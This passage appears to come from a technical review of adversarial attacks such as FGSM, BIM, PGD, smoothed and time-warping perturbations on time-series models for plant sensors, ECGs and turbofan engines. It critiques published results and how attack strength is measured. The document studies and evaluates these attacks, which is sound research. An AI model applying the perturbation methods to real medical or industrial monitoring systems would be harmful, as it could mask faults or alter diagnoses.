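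Other relations involve more than two sensors. Suppose a pipe splits in two, so flow 1 must equal flow 2 plus flow 3, and the gradients are 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3. FGSM raises the first two flows by ε and lowers the third by ε, for a gain of 1.2ε. This breaks the balance, because flow 1 rises while the sum of flows 2 and 3 stays the same. The best perturbation that preserves the balance raises flows 1 and 2 by ε and leaves flow 3 unchanged, for a gain of 0.9ε. FGSM cannot produce it, because a sign step moves every reading with a nonzero gradient.

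An iterative attack can handle this by projecting onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the balance and the limit on each sensor. Clipping each reading separately isn't enough, because it can upset the balance again.

Ghosh and colleagues consider the physics of the plant too complex to model, so they use simpler checks. These keep sensor values within valid ranges, protect on/off actuator signals such as the state of a pump, and require the same perturbation wherever windows overlap. They tried two ways of meeting the overlap requirement, and the resulting accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points for all but one of six attacks. They report no runs without the checks, so it is unknown how much the checks weaken the attacks.

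They also limit how fast the perturbation can change:

‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂ < 2τ

To enforce this, they choose ε smaller than τ. That works for one sensor, which can change by at most 2ε from one step to the next. But if all 51 channels reverse at once, the Euclidean length of the change is 2ε√51, about seven times as large. The rule only reduces ε, so even one sensor's perturbation may not be smooth and can still jump between +ε and −ε at every step.

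Their own attack, CorrShift, uses the detector's outputs instead of gradients. It adds a constant to each sensor's readings over a batch of time steps, moving positively correlated sensors in the same direction and negatively correlated ones in opposite directions. With changes limited to 1% of each sensor's range, it lowered accuracy to below 4% on nine of the 14 detectors. This result doesn't show that respecting physical relations makes an attack stronger, because CorrShift also tries many perturbations on the actual detector and keeps the best, while FGSM and PGD had to transfer from the imitation model.

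The printed algorithm also differs from the description. It moves every unprotected sensor by its full budget, however weak the correlation, and it moves the starting sensor twice, which exceeds the budget.

### Smooth perturbations

People notice isolated changes more easily in a line plot than in a photograph. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) illustrate this by changing one pixel of an image and one point of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, by 37.72%. The change is hard to find in the image but obvious in the ECG. Sign attacks add such jumps wherever the gradient changes sign.

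Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD left square-wave patterns that a heart couldn't produce. Their alternative, smooth adversarial perturbations, runs PGD on a hidden array θ and adds a smoothed version of it to the signal:

δ = (1/5) Σᵢ θ ∗ Kᵢ

Here ∗ is convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. K₁ to K₅ are bell-shaped sets of weights covering 5 to 19 time steps. Each set adds up to 1, so if every entry of θ lies between −ε and +ε, every entry of δ does too, and the smooth perturbations stay inside the original L∞ ball.

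With these weights, a perturbation that changes sign at every step shrinks to about 4% of its size, while a constant one is unchanged except near the ends of the recording. Smoothing a PGD perturbation after the attack has finished could therefore remove most of its effect. Han and colleagues instead include the smoothing in the gradient calculation, so the attack searches for perturbations that still work after smoothing.

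The first-order cost is easy to estimate. If the matrix M represents the smoothing, then δ = Mθ and

first-order gain = ε‖Mᵀg‖₁

For symmetric weights, this amounts to smoothing the gradient and summing the absolute values. Smoothing removes little of the gain if neighbouring gradients mostly have the same sign, but nearly all of it if their signs alternate. The same formula covers masks, redundant sensors and shared readings, with a different M for each.

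The smooth attack changed the diagnosis in 74% of the ECGs that a 13-layer convolutional network had classified correctly. Han and colleagues give no success rate for ordinary PGD, so the effect of smoothness on the success rate is unknown for this network. To test how visible the perturbations were, they asked two medical specialists, one of them in cardiac electrophysiology, to tell original ECGs from attacked ones in 100 pairs per method. The specialists were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% for the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the smooth perturbations were much harder to see but still sometimes visible. In a separate test with 250 pairs, the specialists judged that 98.6% of the attacked ECGs still belonged to the same class as the originals, which supports keeping the original label.

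Later ECG studies reused the method. *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022) tests networks with both PGD and the smooth attack. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) also perturbs a compressed representation of the signal, which a decoder network turns back into a plausible ECG. *ECGadv* (2019), which appeared a few months before the work of Han and colleagues, instead replaced the usual distance with a measure of smoothness. Most people in its survey found the resulting changes less noticeable than those made under a Euclidean distance, and three cardiologists gave the attacked ECGs the same labels as the originals.

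In forecasting, Su and colleagues tested TCA, an attack by Shen and Li that replaces BIM's clipping with a rule based on the similarity between the perturbed and original windows. TCA's average effect was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points smaller than BIM's on each of the three datasets. This difference may come from TCA's loss function rather than its similarity rule. On traffic data, TCA's results were identical to those of ATSG, which maximises absolute error, so the two attacks may share a loss function that puts both at a disadvantage when the measure is squared error.

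Summing gradients over windows also seems to produce smoother perturbations, as Su and colleagues observed in their plots. Neighbouring time steps share nearly all their windows, so if the gradient pattern changes slowly from one window to the next, their summed gradients will be similar and usually have the same sign.

### Distances that allow shifts in time

An L∞ ball also excludes some changes that hardly matter. For example, moving the peak in the series 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 one step later gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, but the largest difference between the two series is 1, the full height of the peak.

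Dynamic time warping measures distance after aligning the two series. It fills a table in which each cell holds the lowest cost of aligning the first i values of series X with the first j values of series Z:

C(i, j) = d(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

The last cell gives the distance, which is 0 for the two series above. Pairing each value with the value at the same time step is one possible alignment, so the warped distance cannot exceed the ordinary one.

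Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, prove that a warping bound allows strictly more perturbations than a Euclidean bound of the same size. Unlike smoothness and consistency constraints, which remove perturbations, this bound adds some to the Euclidean set, so the true worst-case error can't fall.

Computing the full table at every iteration would be slow, so the attack fixes a random alignment and uses the distance along it, which is an upper limit on the warped distance. The time to compute each distance then grows in proportion to the window length instead of its square. The attack lowers a loss that adds this distance to a term for the chosen wrong class and subtracts a fraction of the Euclidean distance. The subtraction pushes the attack towards perturbations that Euclidean attacks would miss.

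In white-box tests on five multivariate datasets, the attack caused every series to be classified as the chosen class. This doesn't show that it is stronger than PGD at equal perturbation size, because it penalises distance from the original series instead of enforcing a fixed limit.

Belkhouja and colleagues also found that some series from different classes in WISDM, a dataset of human activities, lie within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other. FGSM and PGD needed a perturbation of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. At that size, a perturbed series may belong to another class, in which case the classifier's new prediction is correct.

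Wang and colleagues propose the camouflage coefficient to check whether a perturbed series still resembles its original class. It divides the series' distance from the centre of its original class by its distance from the centre of the wrong class, after scaling each distance by the spread of that class. A value above 1 means the series is now closer, on this scaled measure, to the wrong class than to its original one, so the attack has partly failed even if it changed the classifier's prediction.

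Neither idea applies directly to models that predict numbers. Regression has no classes, so there are no class centres to compare, and a shift in time may change the correct answer. If a peak in power use arrives an hour late, the day's power curve has almost the same shape, but the right forecast for the next hour may be quite different.

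## All four attacks on a turbofan engine model

Kundu and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and PGD with restarts on the same engines and networks at the same epsilon. Their only constraint on the perturbation was the L∞ bound. On average, the error increased with each attack in that order. This ranking is plausible, but several details of the results don't fit the reported settings.

The study extends the 2020 prognostics paper by Mode and Hoque, adding the two PGD attacks, a fourth network and a defence. It probably reused the earlier results, because the clean errors and the growth factors under FGSM and BIM at ε = 0.3 are the same in both papers.

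### Engines, networks and settings

The data come from FD001, the simplest part of C-MAPSS. Each of its 100 test recordings stops before the engine fails, and the network predicts how many cycles remain. Kundu and colleagues used the 14 sensors that vary and attacked the 37 test engines with at least 150 cycles of data. Their plots show one prediction per engine, so each RMSE on this subset seems to be calculated from 37 predictions.

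The fourth network, a bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM), reads the window both forwards and backwards.

| Network | Window (cycles) | Readings per window | Clean RMSE, full test set | Clean RMSE, 37 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100 | 1,400 | 9.93 | 7.92 |
| LSTM | 80 | 1,120 | 8.80 | 5.83 |
| GRU | 80 | 1,120 | 7.62 | 5.77 |
| Bi-LSTM | 60 | 840 | 8.43 | 5.81 |

Selecting engines with long recordings lowered the clean RMSE by 20% to 34%. Even on the full test set, the errors are low compared with the RMSE of 13.28 that *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports for a newer LSTM on FD001. The long windows may explain some of the difference, since the shortest test recording has only 31 cycles and can't fill any of them.

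All four attacks used ε = 0.3, and the iterative ones ran for 100 steps with a step ratio of 1. The paper reports conflicting restart counts, but the one given for the main results is 30.

### Average error under each attack

The table gives the RMSE in cycles for the 37 engines.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 18.35 | 31.23 | 40.94 | 45.38 |
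| LSTM | 5.83 | 13.65 | 26.35 | 37.07 | 42.38 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 11.22 | 25.79 | 36.14 | 40.56 |
| Bi-LSTM | 5.81 | 12.77 | 26.23 | 36.97 | 41.03 |

FGSM roughly doubled the error, and PGD with restarts multiplied it by 5.7 to 7.3. The CNN had the largest error under every attack. But its clean error was also the largest, so under the three iterative attacks its error grew by the smallest factor.

These factors depend heavily on the low clean errors. The LSTM's RMSE of 42.38 under PGD with restarts is 7.3 times its own clean RMSE but 3.2 times the newer LSTM's 13.28.

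Some of the published summaries overstate the results. Kundu and colleagues report in their abstract an error of up to 11 times the clean one, but the largest factor at ε = 0.3 is 7.3. They also describe their two PGD attacks as up to four times as effective as FGSM and BIM, although PGD with restarts reached at most 3.6 times the RMSE of FGSM and 1.6 times that of BIM. Mode and Hoque report that FGSM increased the CNN's RMSE by 231%, but the attacked RMSE is 231% of the clean one, an increase of 131%.

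Kundu and colleagues also attacked the GRU at larger epsilons, up to 1.3.

| ε | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.22 | 25.79 | 36.14 | 40.56 |
| 1.3 | 32.78 | 61.34 | 75.53 | 82.89 |

The paper sets α = ε/I for BIM, so its steps presumably grew with epsilon. By the end of the range, FGSM's RMSE had almost stopped rising. Mode and Hoque report 32.63 at ε = 1.2, almost the same as at 1.3, while BIM's RMSE rose from 53.67 to 61.34. PGD's lead over BIM shrank from 40% at ε = 0.3 to 23% at ε = 1.3.

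### Two engines where the order differs

The averages hide large differences between engines. The table shows the CNN's predictions for two of them, in cycles.

| Engine | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 125 | 176 | 250 | 234 | 239 |
| 4 | 132 | 97 | 78 | 70 | 75 |

The attacks made engine 33 look healthier than it was and engine 4 look more worn. Kundu and colleagues don't list the true values, but the clean RMSE bounds them. The 37 squared clean errors total 37 × 7.92², or about 2,321, so no single clean error can exceed 48 cycles. So the true value is at most 173 for engine 33 and at least 84 for engine 4. Given these limits, BIM caused the largest error on engine 33 and plain PGD the largest on engine 4.

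BIM can beat PGD with restarts on a single engine because none of the random runs starts at the original window, as BIM does. Plain PGD's better result is harder to explain. Even if its run wasn't one of the 30, it had only a 1 in 31 chance of beating them all. Perhaps the program didn't keep the best run for each engine, in which case the paper understates the RMSE of PGD with restarts.

A single engine, such as engine 33, can also strongly affect the average. If the clean prediction for that engine was correct, the error of 125 cycles under BIM accounts for 43% of the CNN's total squared error for that attack. Small differences in RMSE between attacks therefore mean little. PGD's lead over BIM is large and appears on all four networks, but all four results come from the same 37 engines.

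Kundu and colleagues plot the prediction for engine 17 at every cycle. Under FGSM, the GRU's prediction stayed almost constant until cycle 104, then began to fall. It stayed almost constant until cycle 129 under BIM, 140 under PGD and 145 under PGD with restarts. Until then, the engine appeared not to be wearing out. The CNN's prediction under attack followed the usual downward trend but stayed far from the clean prediction.

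### Why PGD did more damage than BIM

BIM's RMSE was 1.7 to 2.3 times FGSM's, so many gradients must have changed sign within the ball. If the signs had been constant, the two attacks would have matched at this step ratio and PGD would have been weaker. These sign changes remove the reason to expect PGD to be weaker than BIM, but they don't explain why its RMSE was 31% to 41% higher than BIM's. Kundu and colleagues describe the benefit of a random start as minor.

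Restarts raised the GRU's RMSE by 12%. If PGD's results are normally distributed, the best of 30 should be about two standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation between runs is about 6%. BIM takes the same steps from the original window, yet its RMSE was 29% below PGD's, or nearly five standard deviations. Either the original window is an unusually poor place to start, or the two attacks differed in something other than their starting points.

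Kundu and colleagues attribute the difference to local maxima, which a random start can avoid. For that to explain the averages, BIM would have to get stuck on many engines and on four different networks, while random starts nearly always avoided getting stuck. This is possible, but BIM's result on engine 33 shows that it didn't always get stuck.

Alternatively, the random changes may be harmful in themselves. In a window of 1,120 readings, nearly all random starts lie at about the same distance from the original window. At a step ratio of 1, many readings also keep part of their random change until the end. If the networks handle jagged readings badly, every PGD run would have an advantage over BIM. The paper doesn't test random noise, although running the networks on the starting points alone would have been enough to measure this effect.

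PGD may also have used larger steps than the paper states. A higher step ratio would have made it better able to correct readings whose gradients changed sign. The printed algorithm leaves out the gradient step, so readers can't check the step size there. The 2020 study's code repository, *AdversarialAttack PHM*, describes only FGSM and BIM.

Finally, the paper gives three different values for how much PGD increases an undefended network's RMSE. This increase should be the same wherever it appears. The table shows the three values for the LSTM at ε = 0.3.

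| Where the increase appears | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 7.82 | 20.52 | 31.24 | 36.55 |
| Test of conventional adversarial training | 7.82 | 20.52 | 28.45 | 31.03 |
| Test of approximate adversarial training | 6.98 | 17.85 | 25.93 | 29.80 |

The attacks rank in the same order in all three versions, so the ranking doesn't depend on which version is right. The size of PGD's advantage is less certain.

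Larger steps or harm from the random changes seem more likely explanations than local maxima, because either would affect most engines and all four networks similarly. Rerunning BIM and PGD with a step ratio of at least 2, and adding a random-noise baseline, would help tell these explanations apart.

### Transferred perturbations that beat white-box attacks

Kundu and colleagues also applied the perturbations computed on each network to the other three. The table gives the RMSE under PGD, with the white-box results in bold.

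| Perturbations computed on | CNN attacked | LSTM attacked | Bi-LSTM attacked | GRU attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | **40.94** | 38.65 | 32.54 | 36.76 |
| LSTM | 40.57 | **37.07** | 37.05 | 27.32 |
| Bi-LSTM | 41.53 | 29.43 | **36.97** | 25.67 |
| GRU | 39.85 | 26.54 | 23.87 | **36.14** |

For each of the four networks, perturbations computed on at least one other network did slightly more damage than those computed on the network itself. If the transferred perturbations stayed within the same ε, white-box PGD had not found the worst case for any of the networks.

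The GRU shows the same problem under other attacks. Perturbations from the CNN raised its RMSE to 14.23 under FGSM and 27.12 under BIM, compared with 11.22 and 25.79 for perturbations computed on the GRU itself. The white-box attack was stronger only for PGD with restarts, where it raised the RMSE to 40.56, compared with 40.11 for the CNN's perturbations. Across all pairs of networks, the transferred perturbations were stronger than the white-box ones in five of twelve cases for FGSM, two for BIM, four for PGD and one for PGD with restarts.

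The BIM result for the GRU depends on which paper is correct. Mode and Hoque give the transferred errors as 12.23 under FGSM and 24.12 under BIM, so by their figures white-box BIM was stronger. The results for perturbations transferred from the CNN to the LSTM also differ between the papers, while those for the other four pairs that both papers cover are identical. All four changed numbers are higher in the later paper by exactly 1, 2 or 3 cycles. This looks more like a copying error than a new experiment, but neither paper explains it.

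The networks also take windows of different lengths, and Kundu and colleagues don't explain how they fitted a perturbation to a longer or shorter window. The Bi-LSTM's 60-cycle perturbation covers at most 60% of the CNN's 100-cycle window unless they extended it. Yet it did more damage to the CNN than the CNN's own PGD perturbation, which could change every cycle.

### Adversarial training and the 54-fold gain

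Adversarial training adds perturbed windows, with their true values, to the training set so that the network learns to predict correctly on attacked data. Kundu and colleagues compare the conventional method with their own "approximate" version, which also averages the loss gradient over batches and replaces the network's weights with approximations from quadratic functions. They took the idea from hardware that uses inexact multiplication to make a network harder to attack.

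The table gives the RMSE when both training and testing used ε = 0.3. Each defended result under attack is the clean RMSE plus the increase given in the paper.

| Network | Clean, conventional defence | Clean, approximate defence | PGD with restarts, no defence | PGD with restarts, conventional defence | PGD with restarts, approximate defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 8.20 | 8.08 | 45.38 | 8.68 | 8.51 |
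| LSTM | 6.08 | 6.03 | 42.38 | 7.01 | 6.91 |
| GRU | 5.97 | 5.90 | 40.56 | 7.03 | 6.91 |
| Bi-LSTM | 6.06 | 5.95 | 41.03 | 7.00 | 6.84 |

Both defences seem to remove almost all of the damage while raising the clean error by only 2% to 4%. The reported 54-fold gain in robustness is for the CNN under BIM. BIM raised the undefended model's RMSE by 20.12 cycles. With the approximate defence, the RMSE under attack was 0.37 cycles above the original clean RMSE, and 20.12 / 0.37 is about 54.

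This ratio is very sensitive to the baseline because its denominator is so small. If the defended CNN's increase is measured from its own clean RMSE of 8.08, the increase is 0.21 cycles and the gain becomes 96-fold. If the denominator stays at 0.37 and the numerator is the undefended increase of 23.31 cycles from the main results, the gain is 63-fold. The defence lowered the RMSE under BIM from 31.23 to 8.29 cycles, a factor of 3.8.

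The reported 11-fold advantage over conventional adversarial training comes from subtracting a 43-fold gain from a 54-fold gain, so it doesn't mean the error was 11 times lower. Under BIM, the defended CNN had an RMSE of 8.29 with the approximate method and 8.46 with conventional adversarial training, a reduction of 2%.

More seriously, the attacks may not have targeted the defended networks at all. A white-box test has to compute new perturbations after training, because training changes the gradients. The paper doesn't specify which network was used to compute the perturbations for these tests, and its training procedure creates the perturbed windows once, before training begins. Kundu and colleagues also argue that the defence works partly because an attacker may not know about the approximated weights, but a white-box attacker would know them.

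The GRU's results at ε = 1.3 strengthen the doubt. With the approximate defence, its RMSE was 5.65 under FGSM, below its clean RMSE of 5.90. FGSM can lower an error by overshooting, so this alone doesn't prove that the perturbations came from another network. But the RMSE was also only 6.29 under BIM, 7.70 under PGD and 8.05 under PGD with restarts.

None of these can be close to the worst case if the readings run from 0 to 1, as the plots suggest. An attack with ε = 1.3 can then turn any window into any other. The first training engine alone has windows with anywhere from 112 to 0 cycles left. If the defended GRU predicts those windows accurately, an attack can make it predict about 112 or about 0 for any test engine. At least one of those predictions must be wrong by about 56 cycles or more, so the worst-case RMSE is at least about 56. Either the tests used old perturbations, or new attacks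 failed to find the worst case.

The defence also worked best when the training epsilon matched the test epsilon. With training epsilons of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, BIM at ε = 0.3 raised the CNN's RMSE by 1.14, 0.37, 0.60 and 1.05 cycles, respectively. A network that resists every perturbation up to 0.7 should also resist smaller ones, though training on large perturbations can reduce accuracy in general. The mismatch had a stronger effect in Krishan and colleagues' 2024 hard-disk study, where one defence trained with an average epsilon of 7 gave a larger error at ε = 3 than no defence.

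### Other attacks on C-MAPSS models

Before the 2023 study, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli's *STEWART* attacked ten networks on all four parts of C-MAPSS. It used FGSM, BIM, the momentum method (MI-FGSM) and a "robust optimization method", which replaces each window with its FGSM version and so seems to be the same as FGSM. The attacks used ε = 0.1 and 100 iterations, again with a step ratio of 1, and the results were averaged over ten repetitions. The table gives the RMSE under attack divided by the clean RMSE, averaged over the four attacks, for five of the ten networks.

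| Network | FD001 | FD002 | FD003 | FD004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 20.6 | 72.0 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| CNN and LSTM combined | 8.0 | 120.3 | 6.8 | 86.2 |
| LSTM | 5.7 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| GRU | 5.2 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Simple recurrent network | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The wider sensor ranges in FD002 and FD004, which both have six operating conditions, can't fully explain the largest factors, because the simple recurrent network was no more vulnerable on these two parts than on the others.

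Kundu and colleagues report that their PGD attacks cause up to three times the RMSE of the momentum and robust optimization attacks in *STEWART*, but they used three times the epsilon and different networks. Even with the larger epsilon, PGD with restarts multiplied their CNN's error by only 5.7, compared with an average factor of 20.6 for the *STEWART* CNN on the same part of the data. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which attack is stronger.

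The two studies also disagree about BIM. Gungor and colleagues found the momentum method strongest and BIM weakest, weaker even than FGSM. They ranked the attacks by averaging over their best single network and several ensembles, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their BIM formula also has the same misprint as in Mode and Hoque's forecasting study, and the misprint would have weakened the attack if their code followed it.

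The proposed defence was to use ensembles, in which a second model combines the predictions of the most resistant networks. This lowered the error ratio by 48% on average compared with the best single network. AdaBoost was the best of these second models on average. It usually combines decision trees, which have no useful gradient. The attacks probably didn't target the whole ensemble, so its robustness to a white-box attack remains uncertain.

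Zhou and colleagues' results on FD001 also suggest that the errors at ε = 0.3 are far from the largest possible for models of this kind. Their LSTM had a mean absolute error of 73.1 cycles under PGD at ε = 0.1. RMSE is never smaller than mean absolute error, so its RMSE was at least 73.1, about twice the 37.07 that Kundu and colleagues report for their LSTM at ε = 0.3. However, the two LSTMs differ in accuracy and inputs, and Zhou and colleagues' model also received the constant sensors.

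Researchers still use C-MAPSS to study attacks. *ConfGuard* (2026), for example, uses an earlier "universal" perturbation, a single pattern designed to work on many windows, to test a safety monitor for AI agents that plan maintenance. But no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of all four attacks on these networks.

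## How the strength of the attacks is compared

All four attacks search the same ball around the original input, so the stronger attack is the one that finds the perturbation causing the larger model error. Many published comparisons don't measure this, because the attacks had different settings or because the measure also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack.

### Measures of damage

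For classifiers, the simplest measure is the accuracy drop. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, reports it in two forms:

absolute drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under attack

relative drop = absolute drop / clean accuracy

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% and a fall from 60% to 40% are both relative drops of 33%. On a two-class dataset, however, a model with 60% accuracy is still somewhat useful, while one with 40% accuracy does worse than guessing.

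The success rate counts changed predictions instead. *GENADA* divides the number of series whose predicted class changes by the number of all series, including those the model had already misclassified. Changing one of these can correct it. For a two-class problem, let a be the share of inputs that go from right to wrong, and b the share that go from wrong to right. Then

accuracy drop = a − b

success rate = a + b

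so the success rate can be far larger than the accuracy drop. Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, tested detectors that label a household's daily electricity use as normal or anomalous. One was an LSTM trained by federated learning, in which each household trains on its own data and shares only the model's weights. Random noise lowered its accuracy from 91.6% to 91.36% but changed 14.2% of its predictions. By the formulas above, almost half of those changes were corrections.

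The formulas can also be used to check published figures. Since b can't exceed the clean error rate, the success rate can't exceed the accuracy drop plus twice the clean error rate. For a transformer trained on the pooled data, noise lowered accuracy from 96.24% to 93.11%, so it can have changed at most 10.7% of the predictions, but Telila and colleagues report 12.5%. Either one of the figures is wrong or they counted changes differently. Counting only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack would avoid the ambiguity.

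For models that predict numbers, the usual choice is between the RMSE under attack and its ratio to the clean RMSE. The ratio can make a very accurate model look fragile. Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, give these results for FGSM on temperature forecasts:

| Model | Clean RMSE | RMSE under FGSM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
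| LSTM | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3 |
| CNN and LSTM combined | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.75 |

The GRU and the LSTM have the same error after the attack, but the GRU was more accurate before it, so the ratio makes the GRU look three times as vulnerable. The GRU's ratio is also imprecise, because its clean RMSE of 0.01 is rounded from a value between 0.005 and 0.015. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 19.

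Zhang and colleagues use a measure similar to the ratio, called relative error deviation, for foundation models, which are large forecasters pretrained on data from many fields. The deviation is the increase in error divided by the clean error, so a value of 1 means that the error doubled. They warn that it exaggerates an attack's effect when the clean error is very low, and they also plot the absolute error against ε.

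This problem affects comparisons between models. When two attacks target the same model on the same windows, both ratios have the same denominator, so the ratio ranks the attacks exactly as the RMSE does.

### The order across studies

Few studies run all the basic attacks. Galib and Bashyal list six earlier papers on time series. Five used FGSM, three used BIM and one used PGD, but none used all three. The table below covers these papers and later comparisons, with iterative FGSM counted as BIM.

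| Study | Data | Strongest first | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 85 univariate datasets | BIM, FGSM | Step settings not reported |
| Han | 128 univariate datasets | PGD, BIM, FGSM | PGD only slightly ahead of BIM |
| Mode and Hoque | Household power, share price | BIM, FGSM | ρ = 1 |
| Krishan and colleagues | Household power, hard disks | BIM, FGSM | ρ between 1 and 1.25 |
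| Chen and Yan | Bearing vibration | PGD, FGSM | PGD added far more noise energy |
| Tariq and colleagues | Anomaly detection | PGD, FGSM | Every PGD step as large as ε |
| Su and colleagues | Transformers, electricity, traffic | FGSM and BIM nearly level, then PGD | ρ = 1 |
| Gungor and colleagues | Turbofan engines | FGSM, BIM | BIM formula misprinted |
| Kundu and colleagues | Turbofan engines | PGD with restarts, PGD, BIM, FGSM | PGD's step size uncertain |
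| *GENADA* | Three univariate datasets | BIM, FGSM in eight of nine cases | ε given only as a range |
| Telila and colleagues | Household electricity | PGD, FGSM | PGD may have exceeded ε |
| Kroll | 128 univariate datasets | Differs between three models | One random seed |
| Galib and Bashyal | Weather, power, EEG | FGSM, often level with BIM | ε chosen separately for each attack |

Iterative attacks are usually stronger than FGSM, as expected. Nearly all the studies that favour FGSM use a setting that could have weakened the other attacks. Some of the results that favour PGD are also doubtful, because the studies allowed PGD a larger perturbation.

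### The main contrary case

Galib and Bashyal attacked seven networks on six datasets. Five are for regression, where the network receives 23 consecutive values of one quantity and predicts the next. The sixth is for classifying whether a person's eyes are open or closed from EEG readings. The networks are an LSTM, a stacked LSTM, a GRU, a simple recurrent network, a CNN and two combinations of CNN and LSTM layers.

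The comparison covers 42 pairs of network and dataset. To the two decimals reported, FGSM alone was strongest in 19 pairs and tied with BIM for strongest in 20. PGD alone was strongest in two, and BIM alone in one. Galib and Bashyal conclude that FGSM is by far the strongest of the three attacks.

The gaps between the attacks are widest on hourly power consumption. The LSTM's RMSE rose from 0.03 to 0.26 under FGSM, but only to 0.09 under BIM and 0.18 under PGD. Across the seven networks, the RMSE under FGSM was 2.4 to 3.1 times the RMSE under BIM.

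If all three attacks used the same ε, BIM and PGD could also have reached the window that FGSM produced. The LSTM's worst-case RMSE within ε of the original input was then at least 0.26, and BIM and PGD found errors well below that. A small lead for FGSM can be real, because BIM may settle on a local maximum of the loss that one long step jumps over. But this is unlikely to have given FGSM a lead of roughly the same factor on seven different networks.

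A simpler explanation is that the attacks used different settings. Galib and Bashyal tuned ε, the step size and the number of iterations separately for each attack and model, with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. If FGSM had an ε of 0.3 on the power data and BIM an ε of 0.1, BIM would raise the error of a nearly linear model by a third as much as FGSM. Averaged over the seven networks, BIM's increase was 30% of FGSM's. The explanation fits this result well, but it is a guess, since the paper doesn't list the settings for each test.

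On temperature, humidity and wind speed, by contrast, FGSM and BIM gave the same RMSE in 20 of 21 cases, and PGD was weaker in all but one. On average, PGD raised the RMSE 0.73 times as much as FGSM did, which is close to the 0.75 expected when gradient signs stay constant and ρ = 1. But the reported step sizes of 0.1 to 0.2 would give a ρ of at least 1.67 over five iterations, the number used in the study's adversarial training. Either the tests used fewer iterations or PGD had a smaller ε here too.

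Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input. FGSM also starts there, so the starting point can't explain why it did better than BIM.

An experimenter can ensure that an iterative attack never does worse than FGSM by adding the FGSM window to the attack's candidates and returning the candidate with the highest loss. This requires one extra gradient evaluation and one extra forward pass.

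### Evidence from multivariate sensors

Accuracy often falls sharply in studies of activity recognition, where a model uses sensor readings to infer what a person is doing. The survey *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* cites a study of wearable sensors in which FGSM cut one network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% and a CNN's from 93.1% to 16.8%. In *SecureSense* (2022), which covers systems that recognise activities without a worn device, FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 35.6%.

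These figures show that one step can be enough to ruin a classifier's accuracy. They are of little use for ranking the attacks by strength, because FGSM already brings accuracy down to 3.4%, and a stronger attack can lower it almost no further. A smaller ε would show the differences between the attacks more clearly. According to the survey, perturbation budgets and test procedures also varied too much between papers for a formal meta-analysis of most questions.

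*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares PGD with a new attack that combines PGD and another optimiser, but gives the new attack a larger budget. Each attack targets one group of sensors at a time, such as the ankle accelerometer, and tries to make the model report a chosen activity. The new attack succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases with ε = 0.6, and PGD alone in 85% to 90% with ε = 0.2. To first order, tripling ε triples how far an attack can shift the model's output, so PGD might have matched the new attack at ε = 0.6. The paper is also inconsistent about which sensors are most vulnerable. Its abstract lists accelerometers, while its list of contributions gives electrocardiogram and single-axis sensors.

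Industrial data come mostly from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024) ran six attacks on three networks that diagnose faults in the plant, and tested five defences. They found the networks highly vulnerable.

*A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* instead measures how large a perturbation has to be before an anomaly on the same plant escapes detection. An LSTM detector needed a perturbation of 60% of the original sample and a one-dimensional CNN needed 111%. A perturbation larger than the sample may well have removed the anomaly, in which case the detector would be right not to raise an alarm. The method therefore uses additional models to check whether the altered sample is still anomalous. As with any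 such measure, a poor attack makes the detector look more robust, because the attack needs a larger perturbation than necessary.

Comparing attacks at one ε also leaves out how easy they are to detect. *ReLATE+* tested a detector based on Fourier and wavelet transforms on six multivariate datasets. With ε = 0.1, the detector flagged more than 90% of the data attacked with FGSM, BIM, the momentum method or Auto-PGD on every dataset, but on one dataset it also flagged all the clean data. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, was harder to detect. On a dataset of hand signals, the detector flagged only 15.6% of the data attacked with DeepFool.

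### Self-supervised models

Kroll tested three self-supervised models, which learn to describe a series without class labels. A separate classifier then learns the classes from those descriptions. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy over 128 univariate datasets at ε = 0.1.

| Attack | Series2Vec | TS2Vec | TS-TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.8% | 7.4% | 12.0% |
| BIM | 21.3% | 7.4% | 8.6% |
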